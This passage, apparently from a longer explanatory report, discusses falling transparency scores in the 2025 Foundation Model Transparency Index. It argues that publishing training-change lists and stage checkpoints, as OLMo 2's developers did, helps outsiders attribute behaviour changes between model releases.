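Outsiders have recently come to know less about training, at least by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, gives developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies are especially opaque about training data and training compute, among other subjects, and an outsider needs to know about both to judge whether anything else changed between two releases.

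The low scores are more informative than the size of the drop, which somewhat overstates the decline in openness, or at least mixes it with other changes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several others. They also scored some of the 13 companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney.

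Scores also vary widely around the average. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the companies fall into three groups that score around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. How well an outsider can attribute a difference to a specific training change therefore depends heavily on which company made the model.

Anyone can download both versions of Mitra and repeat the knockouts, but the weights don't come with a list of what changed in training. A developer could help considerably by publishing such a list with each release, the checkpoints after each training stage and, if the budget allows, a second run of the old recipe with a new seed. OLMo 2's developers published both the fine-tuning data and the stage checkpoints, so Laubrock could determine that the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, search the data for a cause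 and draw the experiment's background conversations from the original mixture.
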